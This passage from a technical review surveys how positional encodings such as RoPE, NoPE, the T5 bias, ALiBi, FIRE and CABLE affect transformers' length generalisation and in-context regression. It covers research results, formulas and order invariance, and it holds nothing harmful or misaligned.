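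At test time the indices are evenly spaced over the same range:

pᵢ = 1000 × (2i − 1) / (2 × max(n_train, n_test))

In the regression example, neighbouring tokens would be about 12 units apart on average in training and about 5 in the 201-token test prompt. The index range would be the same in both, and random sampling would have produced many gaps of about 5 units during training. The maximum in the formula keeps the tokens of very short prompts from spreading too far apart.

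Shimizu and colleagues tested random fractions as position numbers on copying, arithmetic and similar tasks, and the gains depended on the positional encoding. With ordinary numbering, the sinusoidal encoding and RoPE barely generalised on copying, reversing and sorting. With random fractions, the sinusoidal encoding kept about 80% accuracy on copying at twice the training length, while NoPE fell to around 20% at 1.5 times the training length. RoPE with random fractions averaged 83.7% on the longer copying problems. ALiBi also improved on every task, but by less, and it remained behind NoPE on several, including reversal and addition.

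An ablation (a test that changes one part of a method) suggests that the gain comes from using indices that follow the same distribution in training and testing. When the researchers drew the training indices from a bell-shaped distribution but kept the even spacing at test time, RoPE's accuracy on the longer copying problems fell to zero. When they changed the test spacing to match, it recovered to 81.9%. Changing the range from 1,000 to 10 or 100,000 made almost no difference.

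The benefit is small on ordinary language. Shimizu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models with RoPE and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks, setting the context window to the median question length. Average accuracy on the longer questions rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, about the same as the ordinary model's accuracy on the shorter ones. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, and accuracy fell slightly on three. Accuracy on the synthetic tasks still declined as inputs grew, and the team did not test models much above 100 million parameters. The test-time formula also needs the total length in advance, which is fine for a prompt with a single query but awkward when the model is still generating text.

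### New distances within a familiar length

Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept the sequence length at 256 tokens in training and testing and changed only the distance over which the network had to retrieve information. The network had to remember the ten tokens before one marker and reproduce them after a second marker. In a harder version, it had to reproduce only the even numbers among them. Random tokens separated the two markers, which were 15 to 25 tokens apart in training and up to 120 apart in testing.

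Every position index had appeared in training, so untrained positions could not explain a failure. All the networks did well within the trained distances. Beyond them, NoPE was the most accurate, ALiBi was second and RoPE was the worst on both versions of the task. According to the researchers, these tests did not expose RoPE to untrained angles. If so, bringing its angles back into range would not be enough to fix it, because the copying rule the network learned also depended on the training distances.

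Training on a wider range of distances improved accuracy at distances beyond that range, but the gain grew more slowly than the range. This was measured in five settings, with the longest training distance between 5 and 50 tokens.

The study's results give two reasons to use positional encoding. Small NoPE networks could not learn the copying task even within the trained distances, while small networks with ALiBi or RoPE were much more stable. RoPE networks were also harder to disturb. When the researchers trained networks on plain copying at distances of 15 to 25 and on selective copying at 45 to 55, plain copying became less accurate within its own training range with NoPE and ALiBi, but not with RoPE. The main results are for the best of five training runs, because the researchers wanted to know whether an architecture can solve the task at all. They report only minor differences between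 runs.

### Does removing the code remove the problem?

The position code is largely the cause of the sudden failures on long prompts. Changing the numbering helped the networks of Liu and colleagues, and slowing the rotations restored RoPE's accuracy at 16,000 tokens. The code is less of a cause at greater lengths, where even the HoPE model of Hu and colleagues, which has no slow rotations, could no longer find the planted item. The results of Panwar and colleagues and of Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest leaving out the position code as a remedy, but this can fix only the failures that the code causes.

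Hu and colleagues found evidence that a network without a positional encoding can still learn a position signal, which could fail on longer prompts. They trained a NoPE model with sparse attention, which selects a few blocks of the prompt and attends only within them, and fitted small networks to predict each token's position from the model's internal vectors. As training went on, positions within the 8,000-token training range became easier to predict. Over the same period, average accuracy on three retrieval tasks rose from 82% to 89% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42% to 1% at 128,000. The model had apparently learned a position signal that suited its training length. Ordinary NoPE transformers attend to the whole prompt, so they may not deteriorate at the same rate, though positions were also easier to predict in a full-attention NoPE model than in one with HoPE.

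The task must also be solvable without a position code. In-context regression is well suited to this because only the pairing of each x with its y depends on position. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers with nine position codes, including NoPE, on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. No code succeeded on every task. Sinusoidal codes generalised when the network had to look up an item by its number in a list. Relative codes generalised when it had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and repeat what followed, which is similar to looking up an answer among demonstrations. Only NoPE succeeded at checking whether brackets of unlimited depth match, and it did so in one of five training runs.

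Finally, removing the positional encoding must not hurt performance much on short prompts. Panwar and colleagues found that networks trained without an encoding from the start perform almost as well as those trained with one, but removing the encoding from a language model already trained with it causes performance losses of its own.

The main counterexample comes from in-context regression, where Lin and colleagues found that the error of NoPE rises at about twice the training length. Liu and colleagues, using only eight unknowns, found that NoPE stayed close to the ideal up to 100 demonstrations, 2.3 times the training maximum, so the turning point probably depends on the set-up. Other tasks have similar limits. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* points out that neither NoPE nor the sinusoidal encoding generalised to twice the training length on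 one of the copying tasks of Kazemnejad and colleagues. The sparse NoPE model of Hu and colleagues found the planted item 92% of the time at twice its training length, 44% at four times and 3% at sixteen times.

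## Relative-position biases that penalise distance

Leaving out the position code was not enough in the regression test of Lin and colleagues. A relative-position bias is another way to do without position vectors. With a bias b, the attention score becomes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √m + b(Δ), where Δ = i − j

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding a bias b to a token's score multiplies its attention weight by eᵇ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. A bias of −1 reduces the weight to 37% of its original value, and a bias of −5 reduces it to 0.7%. The designs differ in how they choose b, and therefore in how they treat distances that never occurred in training.

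### The T5 bias

The T5 language model, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), learns 32 numbers for each head, r₀ to r₃₁, and assigns every distance to one of them. When a token can only look backwards, the rule is

- Δ below 16: use r with index Δ
- Δ from 16 to 127: use r with index 16 + 16 × log(Δ/16) / log 8, rounded down
- Δ of 128 or more: use r₃₁

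Each of the nearest 16 distances has its own number. Larger distances fall into progressively wider buckets, so distances 99 to 112 share one number and all distances from 113 upwards share r₃₁. A single layer therefore cannot distinguish a token 200 places back from one 2,000 places back, although later layers can by combining local information from earlier ones.

A distance longer than any seen in training gets a bias that training has already fitted, provided that the training sequences were long enough to reach the last bucket. T5 trained on 512 tokens, which is long enough. The 81-token regression prompts would be too short, because their largest distance is 80. Training on them would leave r₂₉, r₃₀ and r₃₁ at their starting values, and the query in a 201-token prompt would use those three values for more than half of the tokens. A learned position table fails in the same way when a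 row is missing.

A trained last bucket can also cause trouble, because it holds more tokens as the sequence gets longer. For the last token, 399 tokens share r₃₁ in a 512-token sequence and 3,983 share it in a 4,096-token sequence, where together they take about ten times as much weight relative to the nearby tokens.

### ALiBi

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, replaced the learned numbers with a straight line. Their method, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), uses

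b(Δ) = −λΔ

where the slope λ differs between heads and stays fixed during training. With eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With H heads, head number h has slope 2^(−8h/H), so extra heads fill in the gaps and the smallest slope remains 1/256. When Press and colleagues let the network learn the slopes, it did not extrapolate well. At an untrained distance the penalty is larger than any in training, so the token mostly drops out of the average.

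The standard measure for these methods is perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means a language model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. An ALiBi model that Press and colleagues trained on 512-token pieces of Wikipedia scored 19.73 at that length and 18.40 at 3,072 tokens, slightly better than a sinusoidal model trained on 3,072 tokens (18.67). A model with the T5 bias also kept improving for about 600 tokens past its training length of 512, but the bias made training at least twice as slow on their hardware. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model with much more training data, ALiBi did best at about twice the training length and remained usable at 10,000 tokens. Press and colleagues expected ALiBi to let language models use more in-context examples.

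Part of ALiBi's improvement on longer inputs comes from how it was measured. The test text was cut into separate pieces, and the first tokens of each piece have little context. Longer pieces have a smaller share of these tokens, so average perplexity can fall even if the model makes no use of the extra length. *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2022) instead measured perplexity on the same final tokens every time and varied only how much text came before them. The perplexity of ALiBi, trained on 512-token sequences from scientific papers, then rose slightly with length, from 5.57 at 512 tokens to 5.64 at 1,024 and 5.95 from 4,096 upwards.

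### How many tokens an ALiBi head reads

Suppose that all content scores qᵢ · kⱼ are equal. A token at distance Δ then gets a weight proportional to e^(−λΔ). One way to count how many tokens such an average effectively uses is one over the sum of the squared weights, which gives N when N tokens share the weight equally. In a long prompt this is

1 / Σⱼ aᵢⱼ² = (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)) ≈ 2/λ

An average of independent noisy values with these weights is as noisy as a plain average of 2/λ values. The nearest 2/λ tokens hold 86% of the weight.

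| Slope | Tokens effectively read | Two-token demonstrations | 50-token demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1/8 | 16 | 8 | 0.3 |
| 1/32 | 64 | 32 | 1.3 |
| 1/128 | 256 | 128 | 5 |
| 1/256 | 512 | 256 | 10 |

Attention maps in *Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context* (2025) show the same pattern in a trained model with these eight slopes, where smaller slopes give wider windows.

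In the regression test, 100 demonstrations take 200 tokens, and the head with the smallest slope gives the earliest token 46% as much weight as the latest. If each demonstration takes 50 tokens, 100 of them take 5,000 tokens, and the same head gives the earliest token about three billionths as much weight as the latest. A bias that suits toy regression can therefore suppress attention to most of the demonstrations in a realistic prompt. Applying the bias only between tokens in the same demonstration would avoid this.

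The calculation is only a guide because content scores differ in practice. A distant token can offset the penalty if its content score is higher by λΔ, which for the smallest slope is one point per 256 tokens of distance. Information from distant tokens can also arrive indirectly, because a nearby token's representation may already include it from earlier layers.

Chi and colleagues tested how far back a model's attention can reach before the model stops extrapolating to longer sequences. They trained 12-layer models on 512-token sequences, either changing ALiBi's slopes or replacing ALiBi with a hard window that blocks attention beyond a set distance.

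| Model | Perplexity at 512 tokens | At 1,024 | At 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi, standard slopes | 5.57 | 5.64 | 5.95 |
| ALiBi, slope 1 in every head | 9.45 | 9.20 | 9.21 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/256 in every head | 5.70 | 55.4 | 96.0 |
| Hard window of 100 tokens | 7.04 | 7.02 | 7.02 |
| Hard window of 320 tokens | 6.04 | 178 | 202 |

Models with narrow windows are stable but predict poorly, and those with wide windows fail at twice the training length. Measuring how far back a change in the input still affects the prediction helps explain this. With hard windows of up to 100 tokens, more than 99% of the influence came from the last 512 tokens, the training length. With wider windows, more of it came from farther back. A 160-token window that had failed became stable when the training length was doubled to 1,024 tokens.

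ALiBi thus works largely by restricting attention to distances seen in training. This helps with next-word prediction, where recent text matters most, but it is a problem for prompts with many demonstrations. Only the heads with the smallest slopes could attend across many demonstrations, and a model made entirely of such heads did not extrapolate.

### FIRE

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*, let a small network learn the shape of the bias. Their method, FIRE, computes

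b(i, j) = f( ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(T, i)) ), with ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)

Here f is a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and training also sets c and T. A token at position i can attend at most i places back, so the fraction passed to f always lies between 0 and 1. A longer prompt gives f more closely spaced inputs within the same range.

Without the logarithm, and with a small T, a token 40 places back from position 80 and one 100 places back from position 200 would both give 0.5, as would a token halfway back at any length. The drawback is that short distances shrink, as they do under position interpolation. For example, one token back from position 200 would look like 0.4 of a token back from position 80. The logarithm reduces this distortion, raising the figure to about 0.8 with c = 1.

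The rescaling begins at position T. Before T, the denominator is constant, so the bias depends only on distance. After T, the bias also depends on the query token's position. Li and colleagues added T because rescaling everywhere made performance on short sequences slightly worse. In a model trained on 2,048-token sequences, the learned value of T was between 1,200 and 1,600. Some trained heads had biases that favoured distant tokens over near ones, which is impossible in ALiBi because its bias always decreases with distance.

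### Biases that depend on the text

T5's bias, ALiBi and FIRE give the same bias to any two tokens at the same positions, whatever the text. Veisi, Amirzadeh and Mansourian (2025), in *Context-aware Biases for Length Extrapolation*, proposed CABLE, which gives each token a learned length uₜ of zero or more, computed from the token's own vector. The penalty on an earlier token is the total length of the tokens in between, multiplied by a factor gᵢ that depends on the token looking back:

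b(i, j) = −gᵢ (uⱼ₊₁ + uⱼ₊₂ + … + uᵢ)

If every length is 1 and gᵢ is a fixed slope, CABLE is the same as ALiBi. A token with length zero adds no distance, so it does not increase the penalty on tokens beyond it. The formula works at any distance because a longer prompt only adds terms to the sum. In principle, a network could learn to measure distance in demonstrations instead of tokens by giving a non-zero length to only one token in each demonstration. The paper tests next-word prediction and document retrieval, which do not show whether a network would learn this.

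In *DAPE* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a small network takes the content score and an ordinary bias for each pair of tokens and outputs a correction, so a strong match can cancel the penalty on a distant token. The authors trained models on sequences of only 128 tokens and tested them on up to 8,192, where the method had lower perplexity than the fixed biases. The network has to run for every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the prompt length, as attention's does.

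### Conflicting results on ordinary text

The evidence conflicts on which bias extrapolates best. The table shows perplexity at the training length and at four times that length in two studies. Li and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on 2,048 tokens of web text, and Veisi and colleagues trained 334-million-parameter models on 1,024 tokens of educational web pages. Figures are comparable only within a study.

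| Encoding | Li and colleagues, training length | Li and colleagues, four times | Veisi and colleagues, training length | Veisi and colleagues, four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 21.5 | 33.7 | 16.9 | 146.7 |
| T5 bias | 21.4 | 24.1 | 17.3 | 243.7 |
| ALiBi | 24.9 | 34.4 | 16.8 | 16.7 |
| FIRE | 21.2 | 21.2 | 17.1 | 102.0 |
| CABLE | – | – | 16.5 | 15.3 |

FIRE is the best method in the first study and fails badly in the second, while ALiBi does the opposite. Each study comes from the inventors of one of the methods, who found their own method best. The studies use different models, data and training lengths, and neither isolates the cause of the conflicting results. FIRE bounds the input to f, which evidently removes one source of failure but leaves others. ALiBi also trails at the training length in the first study, so its penalty can reduce accuracy even without extrapolation.

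### Seven function-learning tasks

Lin and colleagues compared NoPE, ALiBi, FIRE and Dynamic YaRN, a version of YaRN that adjusts its rescaling to the prompt length, on seven tasks where the order of demonstrations carries no information. One task is linear regression, and the other six map binary vectors to binary labels. For each method, they trained a decoder modelled on Llama 2 from scratch, with 16 layers, 8 heads and 25 million parameters. They drew new inputs and rules at every training step and averaged each test result over 1,280 sequences.

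| Task | Hidden rule | Result beyond the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | y = w · x | NoPE's error rises from about twice the training length; the other three extrapolate |
| Sparse majority | The more common value among a hidden subset of entries | ALiBi and FIRE keep improving; Dynamic YaRN does not generalise |
| Integer halfspace | Whether w · x exceeds 0.5 | As for sparse majority |
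| 0–1 threshold | Whether w · x exceeds a hidden number from −3 to 3, with w made of −1, 0 and 1 | FIRE loses accuracy |
| Conjunction | AND of a hidden subset, with some entries negated | All four perform similarly |
| Disjunction | OR of a hidden subset, with some entries negated | All four perform similarly |
| Parity | Whether a hidden subset contains an odd number of ones | All four stay near chance |

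The conjunction and disjunction tasks are of little use for comparing position codes, because most answers are the same and a predictor that always gives the common answer does very well. Parity is also of little use, since none of the networks learned it. On the remaining four tasks, ALiBi is the only encoding for which the researchers report no decline. NoPE was the weakest on the threshold task within the training range, so a position code can help even when the order of the demonstrations is irrelevant.

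They repeated the regression test with networks of 12, 25 and 84 million parameters, using NoPE, FIRE and Dynamic YaRN. The smallest networks did not match least squares, and results stabilised once the networks were large enough. NoPE got worse with size, so a larger network does not fix its failure on long prompts.

According to the abstract, the best encoding extends the input to more than eight times the training length, but the lengths given in the paper support four to five times at most. The introductory experiment goes from 40 demonstrations to 100, which is 2.5 times. The longest prompt specified has 200 demonstrations, which is five times 40, or four times the 50 described elsewhere in the paper as the model's maximum length. An eightfold extension would need 320 to 400 demonstrations. The 200-demonstration prompts consisted of repeated examples and were used to examine attention,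 not accuracy.

### Repeated examples and the order of demonstrations

If a prompt contains the query's input, the network can look it up and copy the answer. Language models do this with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Lin and colleagues tested for them by repeating a block of 50 demonstrations four times and asking for an answer already in the prompt. With NoPE, the query attended to the earlier copies of that answer. With ALiBi, FIRE and Dynamic YaRN, the pattern was much less clear.

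The researchers then filled the whole prompt with copies of a single demonstration and repeatedly asked for its answer. A network that looks up answers should be correct from the second copy onwards. NoPE and Dynamic YaRN were, but ALiBi's error grew as the prompt lengthened, and FIRE's error changed even within the training length. The researchers suggest that training with a positional encoding causes a form of overfitting to position, and conclude that the encodings improve extrapolation but weaken induction.

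ALiBi's narrow window cannot explain its failure on this test, because the token just before the query is always the correct answer at any prompt length. A prompt of identical demonstrations is unlike anything in training, where every input was random, so the test shows that ALiBi and FIRE perform worse on an unusual prompt. Whether performance on this test depends on induction heads is uncertain, because Dynamic YaRN passed despite its weak induction pattern.

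The serial-position test measured whether accuracy depends on where the useful demonstrations appear in a prompt. Language models often use information at the start or end of a prompt better than information in the middle. For the sparse majority task, the researchers built prompts from 32 ordinary demonstrations, filler that repeated the last of them, a block containing the answers to eight queries, and finally the queries themselves. They placed the answer block at the start, middle or end of the prompt. NoPE, FIRE and Dynamic YaRN were each about equally accurate in all three cases, while ALiBi was most accurate when the block was at the end.

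They infer that a language model's weakness in the middle of a prompt comes from its training data rather than its positional encoding. Experiments on small networks trained on unordered data cannot establish this for language models, which learn from strongly ordered text. The ALiBi result matches what its formula predicts, but the filler consists of repeated examples, which ALiBi handles badly for other reasons.

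### Should a recency bias hurt?

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, ALiBi predicted better than NoPE on long prompts, even though favouring recent demonstrations should waste evidence when all of them matter equally. In both regression and sparse majority, ALiBi's attention, averaged over heads, concentrated on nearby tokens, while NoPE's spread evenly over the prompt. Lin and colleagues conclude that recency bias supports length generalisation when the data are simple and every token matters equally.

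Their regression task was unlikely to reveal any harm from ALiBi's distance penalty. The labels are noiseless and x has 20 entries, so the last 20 demonstrations are enough to determine w, and the head with ALiBi's smallest slope can use about 256 two-token demonstrations. The steady error on long prompts therefore shows that ALiBi is stable, but not whether it can use more demonstrations when a task requires them. The sparse majority and halfspace results are better evidence of that, because accuracy kept rising past the training length, though those prompts probably still fitted within the widest window.

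If the answers were noisy, a network that could use just the last 256 of 1,000 demonstrations would have only about 6% more error than one that used them all. With 20 unknowns and noise variance σ², the least-squares formula gives an expected error of 1.085σ² with 256 demonstrations and 1.02σ² with 1,000.

The loss of accuracy is much larger when demonstrations are long. A window of ten 50-token demonstrations supplies ten equations for 20 unknowns, so half of the original error remains even with exact answers. Adding demonstrations to the start of the prompt would not reduce it, because they would fall outside the window. These figures come from treating the network as least squares applied to the widest window. This leaves out strong content matches and relaying between layers, so a real network may do better.

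Li and colleagues ran a more direct test on long documents. They took models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, fine-tuned them at 8,192 tokens on each of seven tasks, such as summarising reports and answering questions about stories, and averaged the scores. Among the 125-million-parameter models, ALiBi scored 15.1, NoPE 22.6 and FIRE 25.6. On summarising meetings, ALiBi scored 5.5 and NoPE 14.4. Recency bias hurt performance badly even after training at the longer length, probably because the relevant passages are spread over thousands of tokens. Many long demonstrations are more like these documents than like toy regression.

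### Why relative offsets transfer

Two theories from 2026 explain why a rule such as "look one token back" still works on longer prompts while "look at position 15" does not. Singh and colleagues study a single attention head that must copy the token K places before the last one. Because RoPE and distance-based biases treat an offset the same way at every length, the offset that scores highest in training still scores highest in a longer sequence, unless an offset that exists only in the longer sequence scores higher.

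To rule that out, they assume that all keys share a common component, and that all queries contain the same component rotated by the target offset. The rest of each vector varies with the token and averages to zero. If pⱼ is the share of the common component in RoPE's j-th pair of entries, the average score at offset δ is proportional to

Σⱼ pⱼ cos((δ + K) θⱼ)

Every cosine equals 1 at δ = −K, so the target has the highest possible average score at any length. They also prove that no other arrangement gives the target the highest possible average score. In their trained heads, the common component made up 68% to 86% of the squared norm of the keys and queries, compared with 1.6% for vectors with no shared direction.

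The rule transfers exactly, but the attention behind it weakens. In a sequence of n tokens, the target's weight is

1 / (1 + (n − 1) r)

where r is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target. This is why accuracy in their copying test faded gradually with RoPE, whereas a learned position table failed abruptly.

The theory covers one layer, one head and a task that depends only on position. It does not prove that training always finds the common component, although the measurements suggest that it does. The theory also depends on softmax. When Singh and colleagues removed the softmax normalisation, the head scored 96% within the training range and 7% at 48 tokens.

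In the same copying test, ALiBi copied the token one place back with about 97% accuracy, but its accuracy for the token two places back was only 11% to 13%, where chance was 5%. The T5 bias learned both offsets, but its accuracy on longer sequences fell as low as 44%, which the paper attributes to distant tokens sharing one bucket.

Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, explain that ALiBi's bias alone can favour only the current token or, with the opposite slope, the first token, because a straight line has its maximum at one end. Attending to the previous token therefore also requires content scores. This combination is enough to match each y with the x just before it in toy regression. Longer demonstrations require links across several tokens, where ALiBi has to depend more heavily on content or on several layers.

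Their main theorem applies to any encoding based on relative distance. A head whose score has a single highest point generalises to longer sequences only if the distance it has to look back settles on one value for nearly all positions far into the sequence, and the encoding can put its highest point at that distance. Copying the previous token meets this condition. Repeating the first half of a sequence in the second half does not, because the distance is half the sequence length and grows with it. By contrast, a model with a learned position table that reuses its last vector for all later positions can keep attending to the first token at any length, but cannot distinguish the new positions from one another.

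Han and colleagues fitted the positional part of an attention head at length 20 and computed from it, without training a transformer, how often attention would fall on the right token in longer sequences. They then trained small transformers on seven tasks with five encodings and tested them at lengths of 30 to 80. Six of the 35 combinations generalised, and the calculation separated them from the other 29 without error. The calculation predicted the results no better than the familiar rule that relative codes transfer fixed distances and absolute codes transfer fixed positions, but it is useful because that rule can be derived from it.

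The derivation assumes one layer and one head, attention that depends on position and not on content, and a single correct token for each query. The last two assumptions fail when a model reads demonstrations, because answering a query requires many demonstrations at once and usually depends on what they contain. The theory therefore applies to matching each y with its x, but not to combining the pairs. One of the paper's tests required a network to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed. The network generalised, although the positional calculation gave it a score of zero. It used content scores, as a model would when looking up an answer among its demonstrations.

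## Treating demonstrations as an unordered set

In regression, position matters for matching each x with its own y but not for combining the pairs. One design therefore keeps position information inside each demonstration and removes it between demonstrations, which turns the prompt into an unordered set. Going from ten demonstrations to 1,000 then adds no new position indices or distances, as long as the individual demonstrations don't get longer.

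The argument for this design is that demonstrations usually come in an arbitrary order, so the best predictor ignores that order. A network that reacts to order makes avoidable errors, and removing the positional encoding between demonstrations should prevent them. The mathematics supports the claim about the best predictor when the order is arbitrary. It does not establish which tasks meet that condition, whether removing the encoding makes a network ignore order, or whether the network then becomes more accurate.

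### Why the best predictor ignores order

Demonstrations are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. In-context regression meets this condition because the experimenter draws each x independently and computes every y from the same hidden rule w. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a rule given N demonstrations is

p(w | demonstrations) ∝ p(w) × p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(y_N | x_N, w)

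Shuffling the demonstrations only reorders the factors in the likelihood, so the posterior over w stays the same. The ideal Bayesian predictor averages w · x over this posterior, so its prediction depends on which demonstrations the prompt contains but not on their order. In *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) define order invariance as the requirement that shuffling the demonstrations, with each x kept with its y, never changes the model's answer to the query.

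Reacting to order has an exact cost. Let f be a network's prediction for one ordering, and let f̄ be the average of its predictions over all orderings. For exchangeable demonstrations and squared error,

expected error of f = expected error of f̄ + expected variance of f across orderings

Suppose the right answer is 4.5 and the network predicts 3 for one ordering of two demonstrations and 5 for the other. Its squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. The average prediction, 4, has a squared error of 0.25, which is lower by 1, the variance between the two predictions. Averaging over all orderings reduces squared error in this way whenever the predictions differ, but it quickly becomes impractical, since ten demonstrations have about 3.6 million orderings.

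The formula compares a network with the average of its outputs over shuffled orders of the demonstrations. A network trained without positional encodings has different weights, so the formula doesn't guarantee that it will be as accurate as that average.

### Tasks that need some order

Without any order information, a network that receives x and y as separate tokens cannot pair them. For example, the demonstrations (1, 3) and (2, 6) fit the rule y = 3x, but the same four numbers also form (1, 6) and (2, 3), which do not. One solution is to join each x and y into a single vector, as Abedsoltan and colleagues did in some of their experiments. Models for tabular data can likewise treat each row as one demonstration and give the rows no position. Text demonstrations have many tokens, so they need a position code within each demonstration.

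In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, Wibisono and Wang (2024) trained small transformers with and without positional encodings. The training data were four-token sequences, drawn from a vocabulary of 20 tokens, in which the last token repeats the first, such as "a b c a". With learned or sinusoidal encodings, the networks always predicted the last token correctly. Without them, a one-layer network scored 0.30, because at "c" it cannot tell whether "a" or "b" came first.

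They also tested an in-context version, where each demonstration is a three-token block such as "a b a" or "c d c" and the network has to complete a new block. With 100-dimensional vectors, one-layer networks scored 1.00 with learned positions, 0.96 with sinusoidal ones and 0.48 with RoPE. The test prompts were no longer than the training sequences, so all the learned position vectors had been trained. In this task, the order of tokens within a block matters but the order of the blocks does not. The result therefore supports encoding position within demonstrations, but gives no reason to encode the order of the demonstrations.

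Some tasks can be solved without using word order. Wibisono and Wang trained a continuous bag-of-words model, which predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the other words in the sentence, on artificial text about countries. Given one country–capital pair as a demonstration, it named the capital of another country with 0.81 accuracy. A five-layer transformer trained on the same text reached at most 0.34 with one to five demonstrations. The text placed capitals anywhere relative to their countries, so the transformer had no regular pattern to continue. When the text always placed a country's Olympic code directly after its name, the transformer reached 0.99 with five demonstrations, compared with 0.79 for the bag-of-words model. The bag-of-words model's accuracy on capitals fell to 0.65 with five demonstrations, so ignoring order doesn't guarantee that a model stays accurate with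 many demonstrations.

Positional encodings can also cause errors. In another experiment, Wibisono and Wang trained a network on six-token sentences in which two related words always came first and last, with filler between them. They then gave it two complete pairs and the first word of a third. Accuracy was about zero with both learned and sinusoidal encodings. They prove that a network with the lowest possible training loss answers with the partner of the prompt's first word, because the sixth token in training was always the partner of the first. They did not report whether a network without positional encodings would avoid the mistake.

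Ma, Xu and Cai (2025), in *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers*, give a theoretical reason for keeping positions. They study whether a one-layer transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function through the choice of demonstrations alone, when those demonstrations come from a finite vocabulary. Without a position code, it cannot. For example, if the vocabulary has three possible inputs and the network replaces softmax with a function applied to each score separately, the output is a weighted sum of three fixed curves, and further demonstrations can change only the weights. An absolute position vector shifts each demonstration by a different amount, so the same three inputs can produce new curves at each new position. Ma and colleagues prove that this is enough to approximate any continuous function for position codes that meet certain conditions.

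The proof depends on choosing the position of each demonstration, so their order carries information to the network and they are not exchangeable. Most of the analysis also allows prompts that pair any x with any y. The theorem is therefore compatible with order invariance for randomly ordered demonstrations. It also covers only single layers and absolute positional encodings.

Demonstrations in real prompts can also fail to be exchangeable. If they record prices over several years, or if later ones correct earlier ones, the most recent should get more weight, but an order-invariant model would discard their order.

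### The causal mask and order

An ordinary language model's output can still depend on order after the position code is removed, because the causal mask gives later layers some order information. Wibisono and Wang prove that two layers are enough for the output to depend on order in general. In their four-token task, adding layers raised the accuracy of the network without a position code from 0.30 to 0.89, so the mask can supply a lot of order information.

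Exact order invariance also requires changing the mask. One option is to remove the mask, so that every demonstration attends to every other, and use position codes only within demonstrations. Another is to block attention between demonstrations, so that each is processed the same way wherever it appears. In both cases, the query takes a weighted sum over the demonstrations, which does not depend on their order. Blocking also requires less computation, because the number of attention scores no longer grows with the square of the number of examples.

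### Order invariance in small trained networks

Chen and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with two alternatives on in-context regression with d = 10. They trained on up to 50 demonstrations and tested on up to 100. The transformer had the same 12-layer GPT-2 design that Garg and colleagues used. One alternative, DeepSet, has no attention. It applies the same small network to every (x, y) pair, averages the results, and passes the average and the query to further small networks. The averaging makes it exactly order-invariant. The other was the transformer with the same position vector at every index.

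All three came close to least squares on prompts of up to 50 demonstrations. At 100, the ordinary transformer had fallen slightly behind, while DeepSet stayed level with least squares and the transformer with identical position vectors did better than DeepSet. Chen and colleagues also shifted the test inputs, so that each entry of x averaged 2 or 4 instead of 0. With a shift of 2, DeepSet failed at the task. The ordinary transformer stayed closer to least squares, though its error grew on longer prompts. With a shift of 4, the ordinary transformer was worse than DeepSet at every example count. The transformer with identical vectors did better than both at each shift.

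Chen and colleagues take this as strong evidence for order invariance. But a vector that is the same everywhere carries no position information, so their best network is in effect a NoPE transformer. Its causal mask keeps it from being exactly order-invariant, and DeepSet, which is exactly order-invariant, did worse. The experiment therefore supports removing the position code more than it supports exact invariance. The tests with exact answers also cannot show whether any network gains from demonstrations after the tenth.

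Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, trained thirteen architectures on prompts with up to 31 demonstrations and tested them on longer ones. In regression, transformers without positional encodings extrapolated better than those with them, but their error still grew with the number of examples. When the task was to return the value paired with a given key earlier in the prompt, transformers with no positional encoding and those with sinusoidal encodings performed best at every length.

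The GRU and the LSTM, two older architectures, did well on long regression prompts even though they read the prompt one token at a time and depend heavily on order. Their good results came from a few lucky choices of training settings, but they still show that a network can extrapolate without being order-invariant. The transformers without a positional encoding show that removing positions is not enough for extrapolation.

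### What a trainable position code adds to the error

*Impact of Positional Encoding* (He and Xing, 2026) mathematically analyses the harm from position codes. The analysis covers a one-layer, one-head transformer doing in-context regression with exact answers. Each demonstration is a single vector containing both x and y, and the position code is a fully trainable table of vectors, one for each demonstration and one for the query.

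They bound the generalisation gap, meaning the error on new prompts minus the error on the training prompts. The main tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit random plus and minus signs attached to the training prompts. A class that can fit random signs can also fit accidents of the training data. With m training prompts of t demonstrations each, the complexity is at most roughly

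without a code: A √(log t / (m t))

with a trainable code: A √(log t / (m t)) + C √(d / m)

Here A collects factors that do not depend on m or t, and d is the number of entries in x. The constant C limits how far the code can change the network's effective rule, which is the linear function of the query closest to the network's predictions. The first term shrinks as prompts get longer, but the extra term, which contains C, shrinks only with more training prompts, so it dominates the bound on long prompts.

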